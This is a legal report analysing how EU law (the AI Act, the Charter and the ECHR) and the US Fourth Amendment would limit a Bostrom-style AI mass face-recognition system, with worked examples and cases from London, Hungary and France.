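# Legal Limits on AI-Analysed Mass Biometric Surveillance in Europe and the United States

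## What would mass biometric surveillance against catastrophe involve, and what kinds of law apply to it?

Mass biometric surveillance is the automated collection and analysis of a whole population's bodily features, without first singling out suspects. Biometric data are produced by technical processing of a person's bodily or behavioural features, such as their face, fingerprints, gait or voice. Police in some democracies already run limited versions of this surveillance. In London, officers use cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people they are looking for.

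Some writers have proposed a far larger system, meant to find the rare person who is preparing to kill on an enormous scale before that person acts. Several bodies of law determine whether a democracy could lawfully run such a system, and judges and legislators have developed them mostly in disputes about ordinary crime, terrorism and espionage.

### The proposal

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. No one has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at stopping individuals and at coordinating with each other. He defines devastation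 as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

Bostrom's argument leads to surveillance when a technology makes mass killing easy. He imagines a nuclear bomb that anyone could build from glass, metal and a battery, and his example from real science is synthetic biology. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. To stop them, the state would have to watch everyone closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

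Bostrom's vignette "High-tech Panopticon" describes what such surveillance could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to an officer, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. Bostrom estimates that monitoring everyone in the world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

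He does not recommend such surveillance or judge whether its benefits outweigh its harms. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He warns that despots could use the surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, that an intolerant majority could impose itself on all of life, and that people who feel permanently on the record might stop saying anything provocative. He calls even a system that a state built and left on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer tracking of key biological materials, but he also argues that a full system would take years to build, while there might be only days or hours of warning.

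Bostrom says little about law. He remarks that a state which refused the necessary safeguards, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community". Most democracies could fit that description, but he does not examine how far their law would prevent them from adopting the safeguards.

### The test case

Legal answers depend heavily on a system's details, so this report uses one test case throughout. It is a state system that continuously matches the faces of everyone in public places, stores a record of their movements and uses AI to flag possible mass killers, with no prior suspicion of anyone. The system is milder than Bostrom's freedom tag in that it does not operate in homes or record conversations. It is harsher in one respect, because it identifies everyone from the start, whereas Bostrom's design has an option to hide faces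 and names until an investigation needs them.

The system works in four steps:

1. Capture: cameras in streets, stations and squares film everyone who passes.
2. Identification and analysis: software puts a name to each face, and further software looks for signs that someone is preparing an attack.
3. Retention: the system stores who was where and when, because preparations may only become visible over weeks or months.
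4. Action on an alert: officers question, follow, search or arrest the person whom the software has flagged.

A court may accept one of these and reject another. For example, a judge may accept a street camera but object to using its footage to build a searchable record of everyone's movements.

Police already scan faces on a large scale. In a pilot project in Croydon, south London, they ran cameras remotely and scanned the faces of almost half a million people, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The force reported a single false alert, but Statewatch could not check that figure because the full evaluation was unpublished. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, describes a £320,000 trial by London's rail police that scanned more than 500,000 faces and did not lead directly to any arrests. Both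 projects used watchlists, whereas the database in the test case holds everybody.

### How a machine recognises a face

Face-recognition software converts an image into a template, a string of numbers that represents the face. It then compares two templates, computes a similarity score, and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen. In *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for an urban surveillance system, each template has 512 numbers and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two templates *x* and *y*, treated as vectors: S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖). Each template takes up about two kilobytes, so storing one for every person in a country of 80 million would take about 160 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop.

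Storage is therefore no obstacle, but errors are. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more of the people it should find. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on images of the kind governments use, the best current systems miss under 1% of matches while making under one false match per million comparisons. But a database search involves a great many comparisons. On 23 July 2026, police at Oxford Circus compared an estimated 50,465 faces with a watchlist of 18,100 people, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). That is roughly 900 million comparisons, which at one error per million would have produced about 900 false alerts in six hours. Officers recorded 12 alerts, none of them false, and made four arrests, so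 the force must be using a far stricter threshold. With 80 million templates in the database, one error per million would mean 80 wrong candidates for every face searched, so the operator would have to tighten the threshold much further or keep only the best-scoring candidate.

The remaining errors may affect some ethnic groups more than others. In an earlier set of London deployments, covering more than three million faces, eight of the ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, though the police called the sample too small to be statistically significant. Human checking helps only partly. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, including pairs of strangers that commercial software had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught some of the mistakes, but they did worse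 on false matches that had passed a stricter threshold, presumably because these people look alike.

All of this concerns identifying people. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of human features "for the purpose of establishing the identity of a natural person" by comparison with a database (wording as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*). Detecting behaviour is different, because software can detect that someone is carrying a weapon or handling laboratory equipment in an odd way without establishing who they are. Bostrom's tag could in principle work like this most of the time, but the test case involves both identifying people and detecting behaviour.

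The two tasks also differ in how easily an officer can check the result. An officer can settle a doubtful face match by asking for identity papers, but has no comparable way to check a claim that someone is going to commit mass murder. Software also has no past cases to learn from, since nobody has yet killed alone on the scale Bostrom describes. Suppose a detector nevertheless caught every plotter and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand. In a country of 80 million with one plotter per million, it would flag 80 plotters and 80,000 innocent people. That is a thousand innocent people for each plotter, whereas Bostrom imagines a public that would accept jailing a hundred for each plotter after losing a few cities.

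### Four sources of law

The AI Act is an EU regulation, which means it applies directly in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass it. It binds the companies that supply AI systems and the public bodies that use them, including the police. Among other things, it bans live face identification by police in public places, with exceptions. National market surveillance authorities enforce it. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, although each state decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies. National courts refer disputed points of interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

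A regulation is also fairly easy to change. The European Commission proposes an amendment, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of the member states' governments adopt it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission's proposal, and added sexual deepfakes made without consent to the Act's list of forbidden practices. Legislators can remove practices from that list by the same procedure.

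Ordinary legislation cannot amend the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same rank as the EU's founding treaties. Article 7 protects private life and Article 8 protects personal data. The Charter binds EU institutions, and it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. The Court of Justice can annul an EU law that violates the Charter, and national courts must refuse to apply a national law that violates it when that law implements EU law. Amending the Charter would in practice require every member state to agree and ratify.

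The European Convention on Human Rights is older and covers more countries. It is a 1950 treaty that now covers the 46 states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU. Its Article 8 protects private life and binds all parts of a state, including the intelligence services. A person whose case has failed in the national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court's judgments bind the state concerned, but the court cannot strike down a national law. Changing the law is left to the state, under the supervision of the other governments. The United Kingdom has left the EU but not the Convention, so the Convention is the only one of these European instruments that governs the London cameras. All the parties must ratify any change to the Convention's text, though any state may leave on six months' notice. National constitutions also apply,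 and Germany's has produced its own body of surveillance law.

In the United States, the central text is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, in force since 1791, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". It binds the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, state and local police, but not private companies acting on their own account. Any court can apply it, for instance by excluding evidence or ordering officials to stop, and the Supreme Court makes the final decision on what it means. Amending the text requires two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, but five of the nine justices can reinterpret it.

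### Two ways of reasoning

European and American judges would take the test case through different questions.

| | European courts | US courts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Is there an interference with a right? | Is there a search? |
| Authority | Does the measure have a basis in law? | Is there a warrant, or an exception to the need for one? |
| Aim | Is the aim legitimate? | No separate question in most cases |
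| Weighing | Is the measure proportionate? | Is the search reasonable? |

An interference is a state act that touches a protected right and so needs justifying. Storing information about someone's private life can be enough, so a permanent record of named people's movements would easily qualify. The legal basis must be public, and precise enough for people to foresee roughly when the state may use its powers. The measure must also have a legitimate aim, which preventing mass death plainly is. Most of the argument is about the remaining requirement, proportionality. The measure must be suitable for its aim, it must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would achieve the aim, and the harm it does to rights must not outweigh its benefits. For secret surveillance and biometric data, judges apply a more demanding version of the necessity test, called strict necessity. Large scale alone does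 not make surveillance unlawful, and in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) the Strasbourg court accepted the bulk interception of communications in principle, subject to safeguards.

The Charter also requires a measure to respect the "essence" of a right, and no benefit can justify a measure that destroys it. EU legislators apply the same tests when they defend their own laws. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union accepted that the ban on sexual deepfakes interferes with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but justified it on the grounds that it pursues a general interest, has a basis in law, respects the essence of both freedoms and is proportionate.

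American law sets a harder threshold, because the Fourth Amendment applies only to searches and seizures. Courts find a search when officials physically intrude on a person or property to get information, or when they breach an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Courts have traditionally treated looking at a face in the street as neither. Without a search or seizure, the Amendment does not limit a programme, however many people it covers and however weak the case for it. Whether collecting location data in bulk counts as a search is still disputed, and the question reached the Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about phone records.

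A search must be reasonable, which in a criminal investigation usually means that officers need a warrant from a judge. A warrant requires probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect that the search will produce evidence of a crime, and particularity, meaning a precise statement of what officers will search and what they are looking for. The test case meets neither condition because it begins with no suspicion and covers everyone, so the government would need one of the exceptions that allow searches without individual suspicion.

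Officers who act on an alert also need probable cause to make an arrest. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police who arrested the wrong people after treating the software's candidate matches as probable cause, when they should have treated them as leads to investigate. Those officers were investigating crimes that had already happened, whereas an alert in the test case would name someone who may have done nothing yet.

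The order of the questions affects who has to prove what. Almost from the first hearing, a European government would have to provide evidence that the system works and that no less intrusive measure would. In an American court, the people under surveillance would first have to show that a search had taken place. If they failed, the government would not have to justify the system under the Fourth Amendment.

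## What does the EU AI Act forbid police to do with live face recognition?

Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited uses of AI. The one closest to the test case, Article 5(1)(h), bans live face recognition by police in public places, with three exceptions that are subject to many conditions. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the July 2026 amendment did not change its wording, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

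The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the most detailed official interpretation of the ban. It applies the ban to a series of policing scenarios but does not bind the courts.

### What the ban covers

The ban applies only when five elements are all present: the use, in real time, of a remote biometric identification system, in a publicly accessible space, for law enforcement. If one is missing, the system usually falls under the Act's milder rules for "high-risk" AI, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the data-protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

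Identification is remote when it happens without people's active involvement, typically at a distance. According to the European Commission, ceiling cameras in a metro station qualify, but a gate that opens when passengers step up to a scanner does not. A sign warning people about the cameras does not make them active participants. Recognising someone's gait or voice, or following them from place to place, can count as identification. The Commission describes a nuclear plant where visitors present their faces at an obvious camera, and the system checks anyone it refuses entry against a watchlist of terrorists. The Commission considers this lawful under Article 5 because the visitor took part. A state could presumably run the same check at the doors of high-security laboratories.

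The ban covers only the use of these systems, so companies may sell them and police may install them. In another of the Commission's examples, police may put cameras capable of face recognition near places of worship, doctors' offices and bars, but using them to identify people indiscriminately breaches the Act. An EU state could therefore build much of the test case's hardware and leave the identification software switched off, which comes close to what Bostrom calls turnkey totalitarianism.

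"Real time" means that capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. The definition includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The European Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place where they were recorded. For example, scanning everyone who enters a concert is real-time identification. Searching the footage afterwards for someone who committed an offence there is after-the-fact identification, which the Act regulates separately and less strictly.

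A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, whoever owns it and even if entry requires a ticket. Streets, shops, trains, stadiums and forests all count. Prisons, border checkpoints, websites and workplaces with controlled entry do not.

Law enforcement includes preventing and investigating crimes, and it covers private companies acting on police instructions. The ban does not apply to a shopping centre that scans for shoplifters on its own account, although data-protection law may still prohibit the scanning. It does apply if the police entrust the centre with the same task. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, so the ban might not apply if an intelligence service ran the system.

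A police version of the test case has all five elements, because it would identify everyone in public, continuously and without their involvement, to prevent murder. Point (h) bans only the identification. It does not forbid filming people without identifying them or using software to detect suspicious behaviour, and it sets no general limit on how long the state may keep a record of someone's movements.

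### The three exceptions

Police may use live identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. Searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons.
2. Preventing a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a threat of a terrorist attack that is "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable".
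3. Locating or identifying someone suspected of having committed a crime listed in the Act's Annex II, so that the authorities can investigate, prosecute or punish that person. The maximum sentence for the crime in that member state must be at least four years' detention.

Annex II has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, sabotage, rape, drug trafficking and trafficking in nuclear or radioactive materials. It does not mention biological materials, although preparing a biological attack might itself be a terrorist offence.

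The exception for suspects does not allow police to scan crowds in the hope of finding wanted people. In the European Commission's example, officers at a city festival compare every visitor with a watchlist of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. The Commission considers this unlawful, even though drug trafficking is one of the offences the exception covers. The scan may be lawful if police have a photograph of one particular trafficker and reason to believe that he will be there. On this reading, the London police's deployment at Oxford Circus, with its watchlist of 18,100 people, would almost certainly be unlawful in an EU country.

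The second exception matters most for preventing catastrophe, and the European Commission reads its terms narrowly. It says a specific threat must be concrete and individualised, which excludes hypothetical threats and general dangers. An imminent threat is one that could materialise at any moment and requires immediate action. The Commission gives the example of a former student who is planning a deadly attack on his university. The police know the target and the weapons, and have learned that the attack is imminent.

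A terrorist threat can be "foreseeable" rather than imminent. The Commission takes the threshold for "foreseeable" from the Court of Justice's case law on data retention, which requires that sufficiently concrete circumstances have already arisen. The threat must also be of an actual attack, not of terrorism in general. A government cannot meet the test just by raising its national terrorism alert level, because "foreseeable" has its own meaning in EU law.

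The difference between the two kinds of threat could matter for the killers Bostrom has in mind, because EU law defines terrorist offences partly by their aim, such as seriously intimidating a population or destabilising a country's basic structures. Someone who only wants to kill as many people as possible may not have such an aim, though a prosecutor could argue that mass murder always intimidates the public. If that argument failed, police would have to show that the threat was imminent.

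### The conditions on each use

Even for a permitted purpose, Article 5(2) allows police to use live identification only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". This limits whom police may look for, but the cameras must still scan every passer-by to find that person, so a search for one person in a busy station can process hundreds of thousands of faces.

The European Commission does not require police to know the target's name in advance. When police have information that a terrorist group will attack at a certain time and place, but do not know which member will do it, they may use live identification if their reference database contains the members' biometric data. They may also follow several people linked to the same planned attack when they do not know where it will happen. The Future of Privacy Forum treats terrorist threats as an exception to the single-target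 rule. The Commission's reading fits the text better, because Article 5(2) applies the rule to all three purposes.

It is less clear whether police could put all 300 people with access to a laboratory on a watchlist if they learned that one of them had stolen a pathogen and planned to release it. The list would be much narrower than the whole population, but the Commission says that police must have reason to believe that the people they search for are involved, and 299 of these people would be innocent. A judge might accept the list if the threat was concrete enough, but the Commission's terrorist-group example does not settle the question.

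The other conditions are:

- **Limits:** The use must have limits of time, place and persons. The European Commission says that the area should not normally be an entire city or country, and that the period cannot be indefinite, although the authorities may extend it if necessary.
- **Weighing:** Police must compare the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm they want to prevent with the consequences for everyone's rights. They must also consider less intrusive methods.
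- **Rights impact assessment:** Before the first use, police must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights, including those of passers-by, and explain how people will supervise it.
- **Registration:** Police must register the system in an EU database, in a section closed to the public. In an emergency they may register it afterwards.
- **Authorisation:** A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance, on the basis of "objective evidence or clear indications". According to the Commission, a prosecutor who supervises the police's use of the system may not be independent enough.
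- **Notification:** Police must notify the market surveillance and data-protection authorities of each use, without revealing sensitive operational details.
- **Human decision:** Police may not take a decision that harms someone legally, such as an arrest, solely because the system has reported a match.

If waiting for authorisation is objectively impossible, police may start without it and apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. The European Commission interprets the Act as also requiring them to delete any reference database they built for that search. The Act has no comparable emergency exception for the impact assessment, so police cannot lawfully start scanning until they have prepared one.

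The exceptions do not apply in a member state until it passes a law allowing them. That law must state which of the three purposes it allows, which Annex II crimes it covers and how authorisation works. A state may allow less than the Act does, or nothing at all, but it may not add a fourth purpose. It must send the law to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it.

### Two worked examples

In the first example, police have intelligence that a named man plans to release a pathogen in a particular city this week. They have his photograph, but he has disappeared. In the second, a government wants to scan all public places permanently because some unknown person might one day release a pathogen.

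| Condition | Named man, one city, this week | Unknown person, some day |
|---|---|---|
| National law permits the purpose | Depends on the country | Fails: no state may add this purpose |
| Specific and imminent threat, or foreseeable terrorist attack | Probably met | Fails |
| Specifically targeted individual | Met | Fails |
| Limited area | Met for selected places, doubtful for the whole city | Fails |
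| Limited time | Met | Fails |
| No less intrusive method would work | Met if police cannot find him otherwise | Doubtful |
| Impact assessment and registration | Can be met if police prepared the assessment in advance | Possible, but would not make the scanning lawful |
| Authorisation for each use | Can be met, if necessary by applying within 24 hours | Fails |
| No adverse decision on a match alone | Can be met | Can be met |

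The named man's case is close to the Commission's example of the former student. The threat is specific because police know who is planning the attack, how, and roughly where and when. It is imminent if he already has the pathogen. If he is still trying to grow it, police might have to rely on the exception for foreseeable terrorist attacks. They could also use the exception for suspects if he has already committed a serious enough Annex II crime, for instance by preparing a terrorist attack.

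Police would have the most trouble justifying the area they want to scan. The Commission warns against covering an entire city in normal circumstances, but police could argue that an expected release of a deadly pathogen is not normal. A judge would more readily approve cameras at stations, the airport and likely targets. In a different example, the Commission accepts that police looking for a fugitive after an attack on a Christmas market may scan the nearby station and the stations where departing trains will arrive.

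The request would fail if police had an easier way to find him. If they know where he is staying, they can watch the address or arrest him there, so scanning the faces of everyone else in the city is not strictly necessary.

A search for one man would also produce few false alerts. If the cameras compared half a million faces a day with his photograph, police could expect a false alert about every two days, at the rate discussed earlier of one false match per million comparisons. Officers could check each one before acting.

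The government in the second example has only a general reason to believe that such a person may exist. It has no target and cannot point to a specific threat or to concrete circumstances that make an attack foreseeable. The European Commission says that police may not use live face recognition in the street for general security or crime prevention, because they would be monitoring everyone without a time limit.

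Article 5 does not allow permanent scanning on the grounds that the possible harm is so great that even a small probability justifies it. This argument from expected harm is central to Bostrom's case for surveillance. Article 5(2) requires authorities to consider the scale and probability of harm, but only when they decide whether to allow a particular use for one of the three permitted purposes. A larger possible death toll can strengthen a request that meets the other conditions, but it cannot replace a concrete threat or a target.

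The government might instead propose a design like Bostrom's, in which software watches for suspicious behaviour and identifies people only after an alert. The European Commission discusses a similar system in a football stadium, where software detects signs of aggression in the crowd and immediately starts live face recognition in that section to find known hooligans. The Commission says the Act does not forbid screening the crowd's emotions there but does forbid the face recognition, particularly because the software triggers it automatically. If an officer reviewed each alert, part of this objection would no longer apply, but police would still need evidence of a qualifying threat and, except in an emergency, approval from a judge or independent authority.

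### National laws and the Hungarian case

The Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to differ considerably between countries because each member state decides which exceptions to adopt. The Commission has said it will publish online the national laws it receives. Notifying the Commission of a law does not create a presumption that the law complies with the Act.

Hungary extended face recognition to cases well outside the three exceptions. On 18 March 2025 its parliament amended the laws on public assemblies, petty offences and face recognition. The amendments required police to ban assemblies that portray or promote homosexuality or gender change in ways covered by a 2021 "child protection" law, which in effect meant Pride marches. Anyone attending a banned march risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. Police could also use face recognition on people suspected of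 any petty offence, including jaywalking.

The most detailed legal criticism, *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska and colleagues, 2025), came from civil-liberties lawyers, who believe the system works as follows. Police film an assembly and send a still image to a database run by the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. The database contains templates made from identity card, passport and driving licence photographs, so it presumably covers most adults. The software returns codes for the five closest matches, at least four of which are normally the wrong person, and police decide which of the five may be the suspect.

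Whether this breaches Article 5(1)(h) depends mainly on whether it happens in real time. Simon and colleagues argue that it does happen in real time, because police have a direct connection to the database and can start proceedings on the spot, so they could identify a marcher within moments. They based this on the text of the Hungarian laws and had asked the police to confirm it. This ban would not apply if police searched the footage after the march.

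The other elements are easier to establish. Simon and colleagues argue that enforcing petty offences counts as law enforcement, though Hungary could object that such offences are not crimes. They note that EU case law considers an offence's nature and penalty as well as its label, and that Hungary's own data-protection law treats these proceedings as law enforcement. None of the exceptions applies, since a march is not a threat to life and an offence punishable by a €500 fine falls far below the threshold of a four-year prison sentence.

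The European Commission criticised the law, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. But the Commission also said that legality under the AI Act would depend on whether police identified people in real time or after the fact, as Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports. The Commission can bring an infringement procedure against a member state, which may end in the Court of Justice. Civil-society groups were still asking it to do so in autumn 2025, after police had banned a Pride march in Pécs, according to ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act*. People affected by a prohibited use can also ask a national court to stop it, without waiting for the Commission.

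Hungary began to change course after Viktor Orbán's government lost the April 2026 election. The government moved to amend the child protection law after an EU court ruling, according to Euronews' *Hungary moves to amend controversial child protection law after EU court ruling* (2026). On 13 October 2026 parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the law's anti-LGBT provisions, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) reports. This removes the legal ground for banning Pride marches, but it does not by itself end the use of face recognition for petty offences, which a separate law allows.

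## What does the EU AI Act leave open?

A government that wanted to run the test case despite the ban on live identification could give the system to an intelligence service, match the faces later, or analyse behaviour without identifying anyone. The AI Act treats these three options differently, and some of its limits do not apply yet.

### Giving the system to an intelligence service

According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as any type of body supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion also applies to the bans in Article 5, so an intelligence service could use live face recognition on a whole city without breaching the Act.

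The exclusion reflects Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. A regulation ranks below the treaties, so the AI Act could not remove that responsibility.

Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) points out that the Act does not define national security, although the Commission's guidelines do. In a 2020 judgment, the Court of Justice described national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including the prevention of activities that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population. A plan to kill millions of people would easily qualify as such a threat, even if the killer had no political aim and so might not count as a terrorist.

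One objection to relying on the ban is that a government would have its security agency run the system. The agency could truthfully say that it was trying to prevent a national disaster and that such threats are its normal work. I think the wording of Article 2(3) largely supports this objection when an agency films, identifies and records people purely for its own purposes.

The objection is weaker once the agency has to act on an alert. Germany's domestic intelligence service, for example, has no police powers, so it would have to pass the person's name to police officers, who can search and arrest. Their work is law enforcement under the Act, whose definition includes preventing threats to public security. The Act clearly applies if police search the system themselves, but if they receive only a name, the government could argue that they used a tip and not the AI system.

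One reply to that argument comes from Article 2(3) itself. It has a separate rule for systems that nobody has supplied or put into service in the EU, and exempts them only if their output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would be odd if the way the output is used mattered for a foreign system but not for a domestic one. The Court of Justice has not yet settled the point.

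According to recital 24 of the Act's preamble, the supplier of a system that openly serves both police and an intelligence service must comply with the Act, but the intelligence service's own use remains exempt. The Act could therefore prohibit a police officer's search but not apply to an intelligence officer's identical search on the same cameras.

France has created a shared system of this kind for vehicles. RIPOST, a broad 2026 public-order law, gave intelligence services access to data from number-plate readers. Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) describes this access as in effect a new intelligence technique. The services may analyse vehicle movements with algorithms, and the state may keep the data for a year, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a critical account by the French civil-liberties group La Quadrature du Net.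 Number plates are not biometric data, so the ban on live identification does not cover them. If France created the same kind of system for faces, the Act would apply to its use by police but probably not by intelligence services.

The agency would also struggle to meet the "exclusively" requirement in practice. A system that recognises everyone would constantly locate ordinary murderers, kidnappers and fugitives. The agency would have to ignore them or tell the police, and regular tips about ordinary crime would undermine its claim to the exclusion. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission also wants authorities to interpret the exclusions narrowly, so that they do not defeat the Act's protective aims.

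A successful claim to the exclusion would exempt the system only from the AI Act. The European Convention on Human Rights and national constitutions still bind intelligence services. Other EU law may also apply, since the Court of Justice held in *Privacy International* (2020) that EU law covers government orders requiring telecoms companies to hand over data for national security.

### Matching the faces later

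If police instead record everyone during the day and match the faces overnight, this is after-the-fact identification, because most people have by then left the places where the cameras filmed them. The Act classes systems used this way as high-risk, so suppliers must manage and document the risks. Police must assign competent people to oversee the system and must generally keep its logs for at least six months.

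Article 26(10) adds specific rules for police:

- **Authorisation:** To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, police must apply to a judge, or to an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They must apply in advance or within 48 hours.
- **First identification:** Police need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time on the basis of objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.
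- **Refusal:** If the judge or authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.
- **Untargeted use:** Police may never use the system "in an untargeted way, without any link" to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or the search for a specific missing person.
- **Human decision:** As with live identification, a match alone cannot justify an arrest or other legally harmful decision.
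- **Records:** Police must document each use in the case file and submit annual reports to the supervisory authorities.

These rules are looser than those for live identification. They cover any criminal offence, however minor, and police do not need a national law that specifically permits the practice, although a member state may pass stricter rules. Suppose a camera films an unknown woman carrying a stolen vial out of a laboratory. Police could compare her face with passport photographs without authorisation, but once they suspected her, they would need authorisation to search a month of station footage for her.

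Matching everyone overnight would almost certainly breach the rule on untargeted use, even if a government argued that a mass killing is foreseeable and so links the matching to a crime. The Commission requires concrete circumstances before it accepts that a terrorist attack is "foreseeable" under the live-identification rules, and a court would probably read the word the same way here. Article 26(10) also limits each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating "a specific criminal offence".

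Under the AI Act, a state could still film everyone, store the footage without identifying the people in it, and search it once there was a suspect. The Act sets no maximum period for keeping such footage, although data-protection law restricts retention. Police could use the footage to reconstruct a suspect's movements after a tip, but not to find a plotter whom nobody suspected.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

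Article 26(10) does not apply yet. The July 2026 amendment, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it and most other duties for high-risk systems. Under the new Article 113, it will apply to remote biometric identification from 2 December 2027, along with the rest of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The same date applies to the other high-risk uses listed in Annex III. In the amendment's preamble, the European Union attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

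Police who already have a system may have even longer to comply. If a system was on the market or in service before December 2027, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Only the first unit of a model has to have entered the market or service before December 2027, so police could keep adding identical units until the 2030 deadline.

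| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 bans, including the ban on live identification |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III high-risk systems, including Article 26(10) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

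The Omnibus left the ban on live identification in force. The ban is in Article 5, which is part of Chapter II, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay is limited to Chapter III.

Until Article 26(10) applies, people filmed in public depend mainly on other laws for protection. Article 2(7) leaves EU data-protection law in force, including the police data directive, which allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. National law may add limits. French police may run analysis software on stored footage in a criminal investigation, under the supervision of the data-protection authority CNIL, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Hungarian police who search footage of a march afterwards do not yet have to comply with Article 26(10).

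Enforcement has been slow even for the rules already in force. Authorities have been able to enforce the Article 5 bans since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that a year after the bans took effect, none had announced any action and member states had divided responsibility among many authorities.

### Watching behaviour without identifying anyone

The ban on live identification does not cover software that only detects behaviour or objects. France passed a law on such software for the 2024 Olympics. Article 10 of the law, dated 19 May 2023, permitted a trial of the software on live video from street cameras and drones at large sports, recreational and cultural events.

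The software may look only for "predetermined events". A government decree listed eight:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- fires
- people who have fallen
- crowd surges
- excessive crowd density
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- people or vehicles in closed areas

The French law bars the software from identifying people biometrically, processing biometric data or using face recognition, and a later amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale restates this ban. The software may not automatically link its results with other personal data. It may only alert an operator, and an alert cannot by itself justify a prosecution or any decision about an individual. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the scheme in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), subject to reservations about how the authorities must interpret it.

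The results were weak. An official evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux found that the software's performance varied greatly with the type of event and camera position. It detected people in closed areas fairly well but abandoned objects poorly. The committee also found that the authorities had not informed the public well enough, according to a later debate in the Assemblée nationale. The French Sénat considered the results too limited and uneven to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it.

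Parliament nevertheless kept extending the trial. The constitutional court struck down a first extension in April 2025, but only because it was unrelated to the transport-security bill that contained it, according to a submission to the court by La Quadrature du Net (2025). A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics then extended the trial to 2027. Article 50 of the RIPOST law has now extended it to 31 December 2030, and the constitutional court upheld most of that law on 14 August 2026, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

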